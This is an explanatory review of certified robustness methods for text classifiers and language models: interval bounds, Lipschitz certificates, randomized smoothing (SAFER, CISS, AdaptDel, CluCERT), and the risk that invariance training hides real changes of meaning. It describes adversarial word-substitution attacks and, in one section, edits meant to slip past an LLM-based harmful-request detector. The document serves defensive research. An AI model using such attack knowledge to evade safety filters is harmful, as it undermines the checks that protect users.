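Training to lower the loss on the edits found so far may leave the model vulnerable to worse ones. Lowering the interval upper bound limits the loss on every allowed edit, but it also trains the model against points in the box that match no text. Jia and colleagues started with boxes of size zero and widened them gradually during training. Using full-size boxes from the start reduced the convolutional network's certified accuracy by 5 points.

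Training again uses the original label y for every edit in the set. An attack might never pick a bad entry in a synonym list, but L_up covers the whole list, so the model is also trained to keep its prediction under that entry. A certificate proves only that the prediction stays the same, and whether it should stay the same depends on the list.

Jia and colleagues took up to eight substitutes for each word from its neighbours in an embedding tuned to keep antonyms apart. They considered making a model robust by treating all neighbouring words as one word, but calculated that this would also merge neighbours of neighbours, putting 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A chain of substitutions can reverse a word's meaning even though each step may look harmless, so they allowed only one substitution per position, always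 from the original word's neighbours.

### Certified models under attack

Jia and colleagues compared ordinary training, certified training and data augmentation, which added four randomly edited copies of each training text. They left out adversarial training because running an attack at every step would have been too slow. Their attack was a genetic algorithm that alters and combines a population of 60 edited texts over 40 rounds.

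| Model and training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional, augmented | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional, certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words, ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words, augmented | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words, certified | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The bag-of-words model adds up the word embeddings of a sentence and ignores word order. The two columns give lower and upper bounds on a model's true robust accuracy. For the certified models, these bounds are within a few points of each other, but the augmented IMDB model's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. Augmentation did much better on SNLI, where the attacker could change only the hypothesis, which is usually a short sentence. Random samples cover a small set of edits reasonably well,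 but not the huge set possible for a long review.

Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The IMDB model reached only 86% on its own training data, which is lower than the ordinary model's accuracy on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not help, though Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. Each epoch took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

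Attacks on the certified model either succeeded after a couple of swaps or failed, whereas many of the ordinary model's errors took a long series of swaps. The certified model had given the original label more than 70% confidence on only 14% of the texts it got wrong under attack, compared with 92% for the ordinary model.

### Adversarial training under an exhaustive check

Huang and colleagues included adversarial training, and they chose sets of edits small enough to check exhaustively. They used small convolutional networks to classify film-review sentences from SST and to sort news items from AG News by topic. Word edits came from a database of paraphrases, and character edits replaced a character with one from a neighbouring key. At each step of adversarial training, they used HotFlip to search for a harmful edit, and they weighted the original and edited texts equally in the loss. The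 results below allow up to three edits on SST and two on AG News.

| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Under HotFlip | Under exhaustive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters, ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST characters, augmented | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| SST characters, adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST characters, certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST words, ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
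| SST words, augmented | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| SST words, adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST words, certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News characters, ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| AG News characters, augmented | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| AG News characters, adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News characters, certified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

On SST at the character level, adversarial training initially looked slightly better than certified training, but its accuracy fell 49 points under the exhaustive check. The model had learned to resist the typos that HotFlip finds but remained vulnerable to most others. At the word level, adversarial training came within 2 points of certified training under the exhaustive check and kept 3.3 points more clean accuracy.

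The size of the search space probably explains much of this difference. An SST sentence has at most 5,136 versions with up to three synonym swaps, but as many as 1.4 million with up to three typos. The favourable result for synonym swaps is therefore weak evidence about long reviews, where an attacker may change every word and there are too many versions to check exhaustively.

On longer texts, certified training has been compared with other methods only by accuracy under attack, and it does not always do better. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares it with ATFL, which trains on examples from a fast gradient-guided synonym attack. With convolutional networks on IMDB, the interval-trained model kept 75.9% accuracy under PWWS and the ATFL model 63.6%. On Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, ATFL did better,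 with 62.5% to interval training's 54.9%. Much of that gap comes from clean accuracy, which was 63.1% after interval training and 72.5% after ATFL. The ATFL figures are upper limits on robustness, and the results for SST typos show that true robustness can be far below such a limit.

### Why the bounds fail in deep networks

The networks in these experiments have only a few layers. Interval bounds get looser with each additional layer because they treat all intermediate results as independent of each other. Suppose the first layer of the toy classifier outputs h₁ = 2a − b, which lies in [1.1, 2.3], and h₂ = a, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The second layer computes h₁ − 2h₂, which always equals −b, so its true range is [−0.5, −0.1]. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ to get a lower bound of −1.3, even though this would require a to be 0.8 and 1.2 at once. It combines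 the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂ to get an upper bound of 0.7. The resulting interval, [−1.3, 0.7], is five times as wide as the true range and includes both positive and negative values, so the sign is no longer certain.

The next layer starts from these inflated intervals and inflates them again. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) note in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* that the looseness can grow exponentially with depth. If the excess doubled at each layer, the 12 layers of BERT would multiply it by 4,096. BERT is also a transformer, a type of network that repeatedly compares every word with every other by multiplying their vectors. Both vectors are uncertain, whereas a linear layer multiplies its uncertain inputs by fixed weights. Jia and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in their LSTM, which processes a review word by word in a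 long chain of calculations. It reached 63.0% certified accuracy on IMDB, 11 points less than the convolutional network.

Zhao and colleagues' solution uses intervals only in a shallow first stage and certifies the deep network above it by random sampling. Other researchers have replaced intervals with zonotopes, shapes that can represent some of the links between intermediate values, and applied them to transformers.

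### Certificates for edit distance

Insertions and deletions pose a different problem because interval bounds assume a text of fixed length. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method for such edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other.

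LipsLev bounds how fast the network's output can change. Let g(x) be the margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of a competing label. The method computes a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′)

for all texts x and x′, where d is the Levenshtein distance. If G = 1 and the margin is 2.6, two edits can lower the margin to 0.6 at worst, so they cannot change the prediction. To obtain G, the program computes a constant for each layer and multiplies them. During training, it divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at 1 or below. One pass through the network then gives both the prediction and the number of edits it can withstand.

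The best model for AG News had a clean accuracy of 74.8%. LipsLev certified 38.8% of the test texts against one edit and 13.9% against two. An exhaustive check of all single edits showed that the model withstood one edit on 62.1% of the texts, so LipsLev missed more than a third of those. LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per text, while the exhaustive check took roughly half a minute. Interval bounds, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted to insertions and deletions, were as slow as the exhaustive check and worked for one edit only. They certified fewer texts than LipsLev on AG News (29.1%) but more on IMDB and SST-2, even though the models had not been trained with interval bounds.

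The restriction on G lowers accuracy considerably. On SST-2 the best clean accuracy with the restriction was about 70%, while the same small network reached 86% to 89% on validation data without it. The team also tried replacing the fixed limit with a penalty on G. In one setting the strongest penalty gave 56.2% clean accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy, almost exactly what a classifier gets on SST-2 by always giving the same answer.

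A small edit distance does not guarantee that the label stays the same. Replacing one letter turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good". A certificate for one edit on the first sentence would prove that the classifier gives both sentences the same label.

LipsLev does not extend to BERT either. Adding convolutional layers already lowered both clean and certified accuracy, and standard transformer attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Transformers also group characters into tokens, so changing one letter can change several tokens.

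### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud replace the single constant G with a table of sensitivities, the growth bound matrix. Its entry M_ij is an upper limit on how strongly output i of a layer can respond to input j, that is, on the size of the partial derivative ∂F_i/∂x_j anywhere in the permitted range. If an edit shifts each input by δ_j, it follows that

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

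Training minimises (1 − β) times the ordinary loss plus β times the sum of all entries of M. For a convolutional network, the entries come directly from the weights, so the penalty takes little compute. For an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, an epoch on IMDB took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval training.

The convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 90.2% on IMDB, above the 89.7% of ordinary training, and 76.3% under PWWS. Interval training gave 81.7% clean accuracy and 75.9% under PWWS, but it also provides certificates, whereas Bouri and Saoud's robustness results are all accuracies under attack. They describe 84.3% on IMDB as "certified robust accuracy", but this is the model's accuracy under PSO, a synonym attack that searches with a swarm of candidate texts. The inequality could in principle yield certificates, but for the LSTM they compute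 the matrix only for the last step in each direction, which does not bound the effect of a swap earlier in the review.

The same caution applies to their most striking result, on BERT. Under the TextFooler attack, their model kept 90.6% accuracy on a sample of 500 IMDB reviews, while ordinary BERT kept 10.3%. They use a frozen BERT to supply the embeddings and apply the penalty only to the classifier on top. Certifying robustness to word swaps would also require bounding how far a swap can move BERT's output, which means computing bounds through all 12 layers.

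## Certified robustness from random synonym substitution

Interval bounds fail on BERT because they have to be carried through every calculation inside the network. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this by treating the classifier as a black box. It makes thousands of copies of a text, randomly replaces words in each copy with related words, classifies every copy and outputs the label with the most votes. When an attacker swaps synonyms in the original text, the pool of possible copies often changes only slightly, which limits how far the vote can shift. If the winning label leads by more than the largest possible shift, no swap from the synonym list can change the result. Researchers first developed this technique, called randomized smoothing, for images, adding random noise to the pixels.

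### How far an attack can shift the vote

SAFER keeps two lists for each word x. The synonym set S_x contains the words that an attacker may substitute for x. The perturbation set P_x contains the words that the defender draws from when making copies, and it is usually larger. A random copy Z of the text X takes one word for each position from that position's perturbation set, with equal probability for every word in the set. If f is the underlying classifier, the vote share of label c is

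g(X, c) = P(f(Z) = c)

When an attacker replaces x with a synonym x′, the copies draw from P_x′ instead of P_x. The overlap q_x is the fraction of P_x that survives this change in the worst case:

q_x = min over x′ in S_x of |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|

If every list has 100 words, and x shares 90 of them with its least similar synonym, then q_x = 0.9. Draws at different positions are independent, so the overlaps multiply. Their product is the smallest possible probability that a random copy of the original text is one that the attacked text could also have produced. The two lists have the same size, so each of these shared copies is equally likely before and after the attack, and their votes stay the same. Only the other copies can shift the result, and they make up at most

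q_X = 1 − q_1 · q_2 · … · q_L

of the total, where L is the number of words. (If the attacker may change only R words, the product runs over the R smallest overlaps.) An attack can therefore take at most q_X from the winner's share and add at most q_X to the runner-up's. SAFER certifies a text with the correct label y if

g(X, y) − g(X, runner-up) > 2q_X

If a three-word text has overlaps of 0.9, 0.95 and 1, their product is 0.855, so q_X = 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. If 85% of the copies vote for the correct label and 12% for the runner-up, the lead is 0.73, which exceeds 2q_X = 0.29, so the text is certified. The attack could at worst narrow the vote to 70.5% against 26.5%.

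If ten words each have an overlap of 0.9, the product is about 0.35, so 2q_X is about 1.3. The lead can't exceed 1, so the method can't certify the prediction even when the vote is unanimous. At this overlap, it can handle at most six words. If every word in an IMDB review of average length had synonyms, the typical overlap would have to be about 0.997 for certification to be possible.

Long reviews can still pass because of how Ye and colleagues build the perturbation sets. They count two words as synonyms if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, then group all words connected by a chain of synonyms. P_x consists of the K words in x's group that are most similar to x, or the whole group if it is smaller. Synonyms in a group of at most K words therefore have identical perturbation sets and an overlap of exactly 1. The overlap is also 1 for any word without synonyms. Only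 words in groups of more than K can lower the product.

Ye and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the bound using the vote shares alone. For any pair of shares, they construct a classifier that produces those shares and loses the full q_X under attack. So a failed certificate means that some classifier with the same vote shares could lose that much, but the classifier being tested may still be stable.

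In practice, nobody can run all the possible copies, so SAFER estimates the shares from a sample of n. To allow for sampling error, it requires the lead to exceed 2q_X by a further

2 · √((ln(1/δ) + ln C) / 2n)

where C is the number of labels and δ is the accepted risk of a false certificate. With 5,000 copies, two labels and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.046. The certificate is therefore statistical, with up to a 1% chance of error for each text, whereas a certificate from interval bounds involves no sampling.

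### Random training and voting

A classifier trained only on normal text may do badly on copies in which most words have changed. SAFER therefore trains the classifier on random copies as well. At each step it takes a mini-batch of training texts, replaces each one with a random copy and updates the parameters using the original labels. This minimises

E[ L(θ, Z, y) ]

which is the average loss over random edits, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst edit that an attack can find. It requires no attack and never checks whether an edit fools the model, so each copy costs almost nothing to make. For BERT, Ye and colleagues trained only the top layer this way and left the rest of the network as it was. On IMDB they trained their models for 10 epochs, compared with 60 for interval training.

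Random synonym augmentation also assumes that the edits keep the label. If one of 100 words in a perturbation set reverses the meaning, a random copy contains that word at that position 1% of the time, while an adversarial search would tend to choose it repeatedly. But SAFER's lists may well have more words that break this assumption than an ordinary synonym list, because they include words several synonym steps away from the original.

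Researchers can use SAFER's training and its voting separately. Chen, Ji and Evans, for example, later ran antonym attacks on models that had received SAFER's training. A model that has this training but classifies each text only once has no guarantee, however well it withstands attacks, because the inequality applies to the outcome of the vote. The inequality holds for any underlying classifier, but the votes of one with ordinary training may be too divided to pass the test, so a guarantee that covers many texts requires both the training and the voting.

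### Certified accuracy on IMDB and Amazon

Ye and colleagues compared SAFER with the interval methods of Jia and colleagues and of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, allowing the attacker to replace every word at once. They used 1,250 test reviews from IMDB and 6,500 from Amazon, where the task has five labels.

| Method and network | IMDB, certified | Amazon, certified |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues), convolutional | 79.74% | 14.00% |
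| Interval bounds (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues), convolutional | 78.74% | 12.36% |
| SAFER, convolutional | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| SAFER, character-level convolutional | 82.03% | – |
| SAFER, BERT | 87.35% | – |

With a convolutional network on IMDB, SAFER beats the better interval method by 1.4 percentage points, or about 18 reviews, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage on Amazon is much larger, although three quarters of the reviews there remain uncertified. SAFER gains most from being able to use BERT.

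An ordinary BERT classifier had 91% clean accuracy on IMDB and 20.1% under TextFooler. Ye and colleagues conclude that their model's accuracy under the same attack must be at least 87.35%. This bound holds only if the attack stays within SAFER's synonym sets. TextFooler's similarity threshold is looser than SAFER's, so the attack can substitute words that the certificate doesn't cover.

The size limit K of the perturbation sets has a large effect. Ye and colleagues varied it for the convolutional network on IMDB:

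| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.9 points |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.2 points |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.9 points |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.9 points |
| 1000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.4 points |

When K is small, the perturbation sets of two synonyms may share few words, so the vote can shift a lot and many correct predictions fail the test. As K grows, the sets overlap more and nearly every correct prediction is certified, but the model makes fewer correct predictions. At K = 1000 it is right on only two thirds of the reviews, compared with half for guessing. The copies have probably lost the words that made the review positive or negative, and the model is very stable because it receives little information about the text.

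### Lower figures in a later comparison

Two years later, Zhao and colleagues tested SAFER on BERT again and got a much lower result. They were comparing it with their own method, Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing (CISS).

| Method | IMDB, as reported by Ye and colleagues | IMDB, as reported by Zhao and colleagues | Yelp, as reported by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, convolutional | 79.74% | 68.60% | 83.81% |
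| SAFER, BERT | 87.35% | 69.20% | 80.63% |
| CISS, BERT | – | 76.45% | 90.58% |

The main difference is probably the attacker's word list. Zhao and colleagues used the substitution table from Jia and colleagues and describe it as more complicated than SAFER's. The result for interval bounds also fell by 11 points from the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues had reported, and that method has no perturbation sets or random draws that could explain the drop. Certified accuracies from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the word lists match.

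Jia and colleagues' table should be especially hard for SAFER, because chains of neighbours join more than a third of the vocabulary into one group. A perturbation set of 100 words covers only a tiny part of such a group, so neighbouring words may have quite different sets. Enlarging the sets would bring in unrelated words. Zhao and colleagues make a similar criticism of SAFER's word graph. They report that SAFER's clean accuracy dropped from 96% to 82% as they increased the randomness to gain robustness.

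They also allowed a 0.1% risk of false certificates instead of 1%. This matters less, because with 5,000 copies and two labels it only raises the extra lead that SAFER needs from 0.046 to 0.055.

CISS avoids choosing random words altogether. It adds the noise to a vector in the middle of the network:

1. A shallow convolutional network, the encoder, turns the text x into a vector s(x). Interval bounds on this network give a distance R̂ such that no listed substitution can move the vector further than R̂.
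2. The program adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of s(x) and passes the result to BERT, which votes for a label. It repeats this many times.
3. If the top label wins at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, a theorem on Gaussian noise guarantees that it still wins for every vector within a distance R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
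4. If R is at least R̂, the text is certified.

For example, with σ = 1 and a 97.7% share of the votes, R is about 2, so the certificate holds if substitutions can't move the encoder's output by more than 2. BERT's depth doesn't matter because the program only counts its votes.

Training adds to the ordinary loss a penalty proportional to max(0, R̂ − R + m), where m is a safety margin. The penalty pushes the encoder to place a text and its synonym versions close together, and BERT to vote more decisively. With this training, the amount of noise hardly matters, because the encoder can adjust its scale to the noise. Certified accuracy on Yelp stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as σ went from 0.5 to 4.

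Certified accuracy is close to accuracy under a real attack. Under an attack version of ASCC, CISS kept 78.3% accuracy on IMDB, less than 2 points above its certified accuracy, while BERT with ordinary training kept 5.7%. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack that combines word substitutions with changes to sentence structure, which the certificate does not cover. Under this attack, CISS kept 74.4% accuracy on IMDB and SAFER kept 66.4%.

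### Deleting words at random

SAFER and CISS certify only replacements from a fixed list. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) also covers insertions, deletions and arbitrary replacements, using copies of the text with tokens deleted at random. Deletion alone is enough because it can make different texts identical. For example, "The film is good" and "The film is very good" can both become "film good", and the classifier gives that the same vote whichever text it came from.

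If an attacker replaces r tokens and the program deletes each token with probability ψ, all r of them disappear from a copy with probability ψ^r. Such a copy is the same as one from the original text. Apart from a negligible correction, the winner's share can therefore fall by at most

1 − ψ^r

This has the same form as SAFER's bound, with ψ in place of the overlap. If the program deletes 90% of the tokens and the top label wins 95% of the votes, five replacements can reduce its share to 54% at worst. Six could reduce it to 48%, which is below half, so with two labels the method certifies the prediction against up to five replacements.

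A higher deletion rate certifies more edits but leaves less text to classify. Long texts can afford a higher rate because they tend to repeat themselves. Earlier methods of this kind used the same rate for every text. AdaptDel sets it according to the number of tokens |x|:

ψ(x) = max(ψ_min, 1 − k/|x|)

Above a certain length, this deletion rate leaves k tokens on average. If k is 20 and the minimum rate is 90%, a 200-token text keeps about 20 tokens, and so does a 400-token text, because its rate rises to 95%. With the same 95% majority, the 400-token text can withstand 11 replacements and the 200-token text five. Insertions and deletions are harder to analyse because they change the text's length and therefore its deletion rate, so the paper derives a new bound for them. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of remaining tokens in each group.

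Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa on Yelp, IMDB, spam detection and the detection of unreliable news, and compared the results with those of CERT-ED, which deletes tokens at a fixed rate, and RanMASK, which replaces a fixed share of them with a mask symbol. The new methods increased the mean certified radius, the number of edits that a prediction provably withstands, by more than 50% on average. Clean accuracy was at most 2 points lower. The gains were largest for long texts.

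Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this corresponds to only about five more edits, because each additional permitted replacement multiplies the number of covered texts by more than a million. They acknowledge that edit distance is only a syntactic stand-in for similarity of meaning, so not all of the covered texts keep the label.

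### Certificates for large language models

Since voting requires only the classifier's answers, it also works for language models that users can reach only through a company's interface. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply it to GPT-3.5, an older model from OpenAI. Their procedure has the following steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the program keeps only a fixed number of them.
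2. The program picks some positions at random and replaces the words there with synonyms from WordNet and from a word embedding. It repeats this to make many copies.
3. Another network converts each copy into a vector. The program groups similar vectors and discards every copy outside the largest group, on the assumption that the others have drifted in meaning.
4. GPT-3.5 classifies the remaining copies, and the majority wins.

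The bound depends on how often a copy retains a word that the attacker changed. If a text has n words, of which s stay as they are in each copy, and the attacker changes d words, this happens with probability

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s positions from n. With ten words, three of them retained, Δ is 0.3 for one changed word and 0.53 for two. CluCERT multiplies Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for the chance that a retained change actually alters the prediction, and requires a lead of more than 2γΔ.

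CluCERT's average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. RanMASK's was 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. Discarding the smaller groups added only about 0.1 words to CluCERT's average radius.

These certificates are weaker than SAFER's. Wang and colleagues estimate γ from the model's vote share on the original text, assuming that the share is roughly independent of which words a copy retains. An attacker's edits need not satisfy this assumption. Their proof also treats a copy as unaffected whenever the program replaces all the changed words. But the program chooses synonyms of the word it replaces, so changing that word may change the synonyms it can choose. SAFER accounts for this with its overlaps. CluCERT also counts the radius on the shortened text, but a change to the full text could affect which words the first step keeps.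 In tests on Vicuna, an openly available model, the TextBugger attack still succeeded on 41.3% of SST-2 texts.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify the robustness of a detector made by instructing GPT-4o to judge whether a request is harmful. Before each vote, each token has a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one from the vocabulary. Across 50 harmful requests, the detector provably withstood an average of 2.02 token replacements. A version that masks tokens instead averaged 2.00.

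These figures depend on an unusual voting rule, under which the detector flags a request if more than 0.0046% of the votes are "harmful". If the program masks each token with probability β, it masks all d changed tokens with probability β^d, so the share of "harmful" votes can fall by up to 1 − β^d. With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, that is 99 percentage points, enough to overturn any majority, so the threshold has to be far below 50%. Chen, Wei and colleagues chose the threshold by testing it on harmless prompts, but they did not measure the false alarm rate on a separate set. When they raised the threshold to 10% or 50%, the average certified radius dropped to zero for both versions.

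They also ask how large the radius should be. If a request is harmful only because it names both a harmful action and a target, removing two tokens makes it harmless, so a detector that follows the meaning can be stable under at most one edit. They estimated this limit by hand for each of the 50 requests, and it averaged 2.12, slightly above the certified average of 2.02. A detector certified beyond the limit would keep flagging some requests that had become harmless. The two averages don't show whether this happens for individual requests.

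The same problem appears in extreme form in another of their experiments, in which the program leaves the first ten tokens of a request unchanged and randomises the rest. When the replacement probability reaches 100%, the certified radius becomes infinite. The detector withstands any number of edits after the tenth token because it receives no information from that part of the text.

### The cost of voting

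A classifier that votes must process many copies of a text for each prediction, even if nobody asks for a certificate, while an ordinary classifier processes the text once.

| Method | Classifier runs per text | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 5,000 | Listed synonyms at every position |
| CISS | about 30,000 | Listed substitutes at every position |
| AdaptDel | 1,000 for the label, 4,000 for the certificate | Insertions, deletions and replacements of tokens |
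| CluCERT | up to 1,000 | 1.2 to 3.5 changed words on average |
| Harm detector of Chen, Wei and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 2.02 replaced tokens on average |

CISS took about 12 hours to certify the 25,000 IMDB test reviews on one GPU, or 1.7 seconds per review. That is hundreds of times slower than the interval method of Jia and colleagues, though they used a much smaller network. For language models behind a paid API, each run also costs money, and certifying 50 harmful requests with a million runs each takes 50 million classifications. CluCERT saves time by looking up synonyms in a dictionary to make the copies, whereas the earlier SelfDenoise used a language model to fill in the gaps. This makes the whole procedure about 6.8 times faster.

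Certification often works almost as well with fewer runs. With 300 runs per review and a 5% risk of error, CISS still certified 75.3% of the IMDB reviews, about 1 percentage point less than with 30,000 runs and a 0.1% risk. For the masking version of the harm detector, Chen, Wei and colleagues calculated that going from a million runs to 10,000 would lower the average radius from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens. Reducing the runs further is difficult there because the threshold is so low. At a share of 0.0046%, only about one copy in 22,000 is classified as harmful, so a small sample will usually contain none.

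## Why training for stability can hide real changes of meaning

Adversarial training, certified training and random augmentation all assign the original label to every edit in a chosen set. This is harmless if none of the edits changes the true label. Tramèr and colleagues argue, for images, that a set defined by a simple measure of distance either includes some edits that change the label or leaves out some that keep it. Chen and colleagues applied this argument to text, where it holds only in part.

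### When no radius works

A distance is aligned with the labelling oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. Distance-oracle misalignment occurs when, for some x, a label-changing edit is at least as close to x as a label-preserving one.

If we measure the distance between two texts by the number of words that differ, the positive review "The film is great" is one word away from the negative "The film is dreadful" but three words away from the positive "This movie is superb". This distance is therefore misaligned with the labels. Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label, which is 1 here, and suppose training makes a classifier stable under every edit up to a radius r.

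- If r is below ε*(x), the training covers no label-changing edit. It doesn't cover "This movie is superb" either, so the classifier may get that review wrong, which would be a fickle error.
- If r is ε*(x) or more, a stable classifier has to call "The film is dreadful" positive, which is an obstinate error.

A radius of 3 would cover "This movie is superb" but also "The film is dreadful". No single radius rules out both errors. A large radius is worse, because it makes the obstinate error certain. With a small radius the fickle error is only possible, and a classifier that has learned the task well may avoid it.

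Misalignment is easy to demonstrate with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a picture with a pineapple, then made a second version by adding random noise that changed the original by the same total amount. The noisy picture still shows a goldfinch. But a classifier that is stable under all changes of that size must also give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch.

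A distance perfectly aligned with human judgement would remedy this, but constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Someone with such a distance for film reviews could keep one positive and one negative review and give each new review the label of the nearer one. Alignment guarantees that the review with the right label is nearer, so every label would be correct. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could construct an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between texts that get the same label and 1 between texts that don't.

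This result concerns a single distance that works for all inputs. Robust training needs only a set of edits to each training text that don't change its label, and small sets are easy to make. For example, a list that only allows replacing "film" with "movie" would be safe for nearly all reviews, but training on it would not prepare the classifier for other harmless edits.

### Altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test pictures, a program rotated, shifted and resized training pictures of other digits to find one close to the original, then altered the original to look more like it. In one version the program changed few pixels, about 26 on average in the successful cases. In another it could change every pixel, but each by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered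 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results.

The table shows how often each model gave the new label when a change to the picture made people see a different digit. ABS and Binary-ABS are published defences against small changes to pixels. The adversarially trained network's training images were altered by up to 0.3 per pixel.

| Model | Few pixels changed | All pixels, up to 0.3 | All pixels, up to 0.4 |
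|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Each column is based on at most a few dozen pictures, but the defended models did worse than the ordinary network in every column. Binary-ABS had kept 60% accuracy under standard attacks with changes of up to 0.4. Those tests use the original label as the correct answer, so a model that still answered 3 after the picture had become a 5 would also be marked correct.

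A certificate does not prevent the problem. Another team trained a model with a proven accuracy of at least 87% under all changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples with that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade examples it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. A model that never changed its prediction would score about the same on both sets, since people saw a new digit in 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label stays correct for every picture within the limit.

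Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against larger and larger changes. Each increase made the networks more robust in the usual sense but less likely to change their prediction when an edit changed the digit. Even networks trained with the size of the changes limited to less than 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network on label-changing edits.

An earlier paper, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, introduced the idea of excessive invariance. They looked for inputs with different labels that produce the same values in an intermediate layer of the network, with no limit on how much the inputs could differ. Tramèr and colleagues say such pairs are common in networks without robust training, but they also cite a finding that in robust networks it is hard to find two inputs with different true labels and nearly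 the same scores in the last layer. That search also had no size limit, so a robust network may separate unrelated pictures well and still miss a small edit that turns one digit into another.

### Features that are too robust

The certified model ignored real differences between digits without doing badly on ordinary test data. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features, which predict the label well in a dataset but not in the task that the dataset represents. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect that number. It is presumably a poor sign in handwriting in general, because people write with thick and thin pens.

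They make the idea precise with an artificial task in which each input is a list of numbers and the true label is +1 or −1.

- The first number is half the label, so it is +0.5 or −0.5. It alone defines the label.
- The second number is +1 or −1. In the world at large it matches the label barely more than half the time. In the dataset it matches about 99% of the time, because the people who assembled the data removed unusual cases.
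- Many further numbers each carry a faint trace of the label.

An attacker may shift every number by up to 0.99, which is enough to reverse the sign of the first number, and with it the true label, but not the sign of the second. A classifier that relies only on the second number therefore never changes its prediction under attack. Scored against the original labels, it gets 99% on the dataset with or without the attacker. But the attacker can always produce an input whose true label this classifier gets wrong. Training for stability against shifts of this size favours the second number, because a classifier that used the first would change its answer under attack and be marked wrong.

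Ordinary training on the same data has the opposite weakness. The most accurate classifier uses all the numbers, including the faint ones. Tiny shifts in the faint numbers add up to a large shift in the total, so the attacker can flip the prediction without changing the true label.

Overly robust features can go unnoticed only if the data contain no counterexamples. If two training pictures of different digits lay within the training radius of each other, no classifier could be both correct and stable on both. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the dataset may contain no pictures halfway between a 3 and a 5. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well made the networks' answers match people's labels more often, because it removed some of the accidental regularities in the data. Networks trained with large radii still matched people's labels less often than an ordinary network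 did.

### How often synonym attacks change the meaning

The first question for text is whether the edits used in training keep the label. Papers proposing the attacks mostly report that the edits do. Jin and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's output was similar to the original, scoring similar as 1, ambiguous as 0.5 and dissimilar as 0. The average was 0.91 on film reviews and 0.86 on SNLI.

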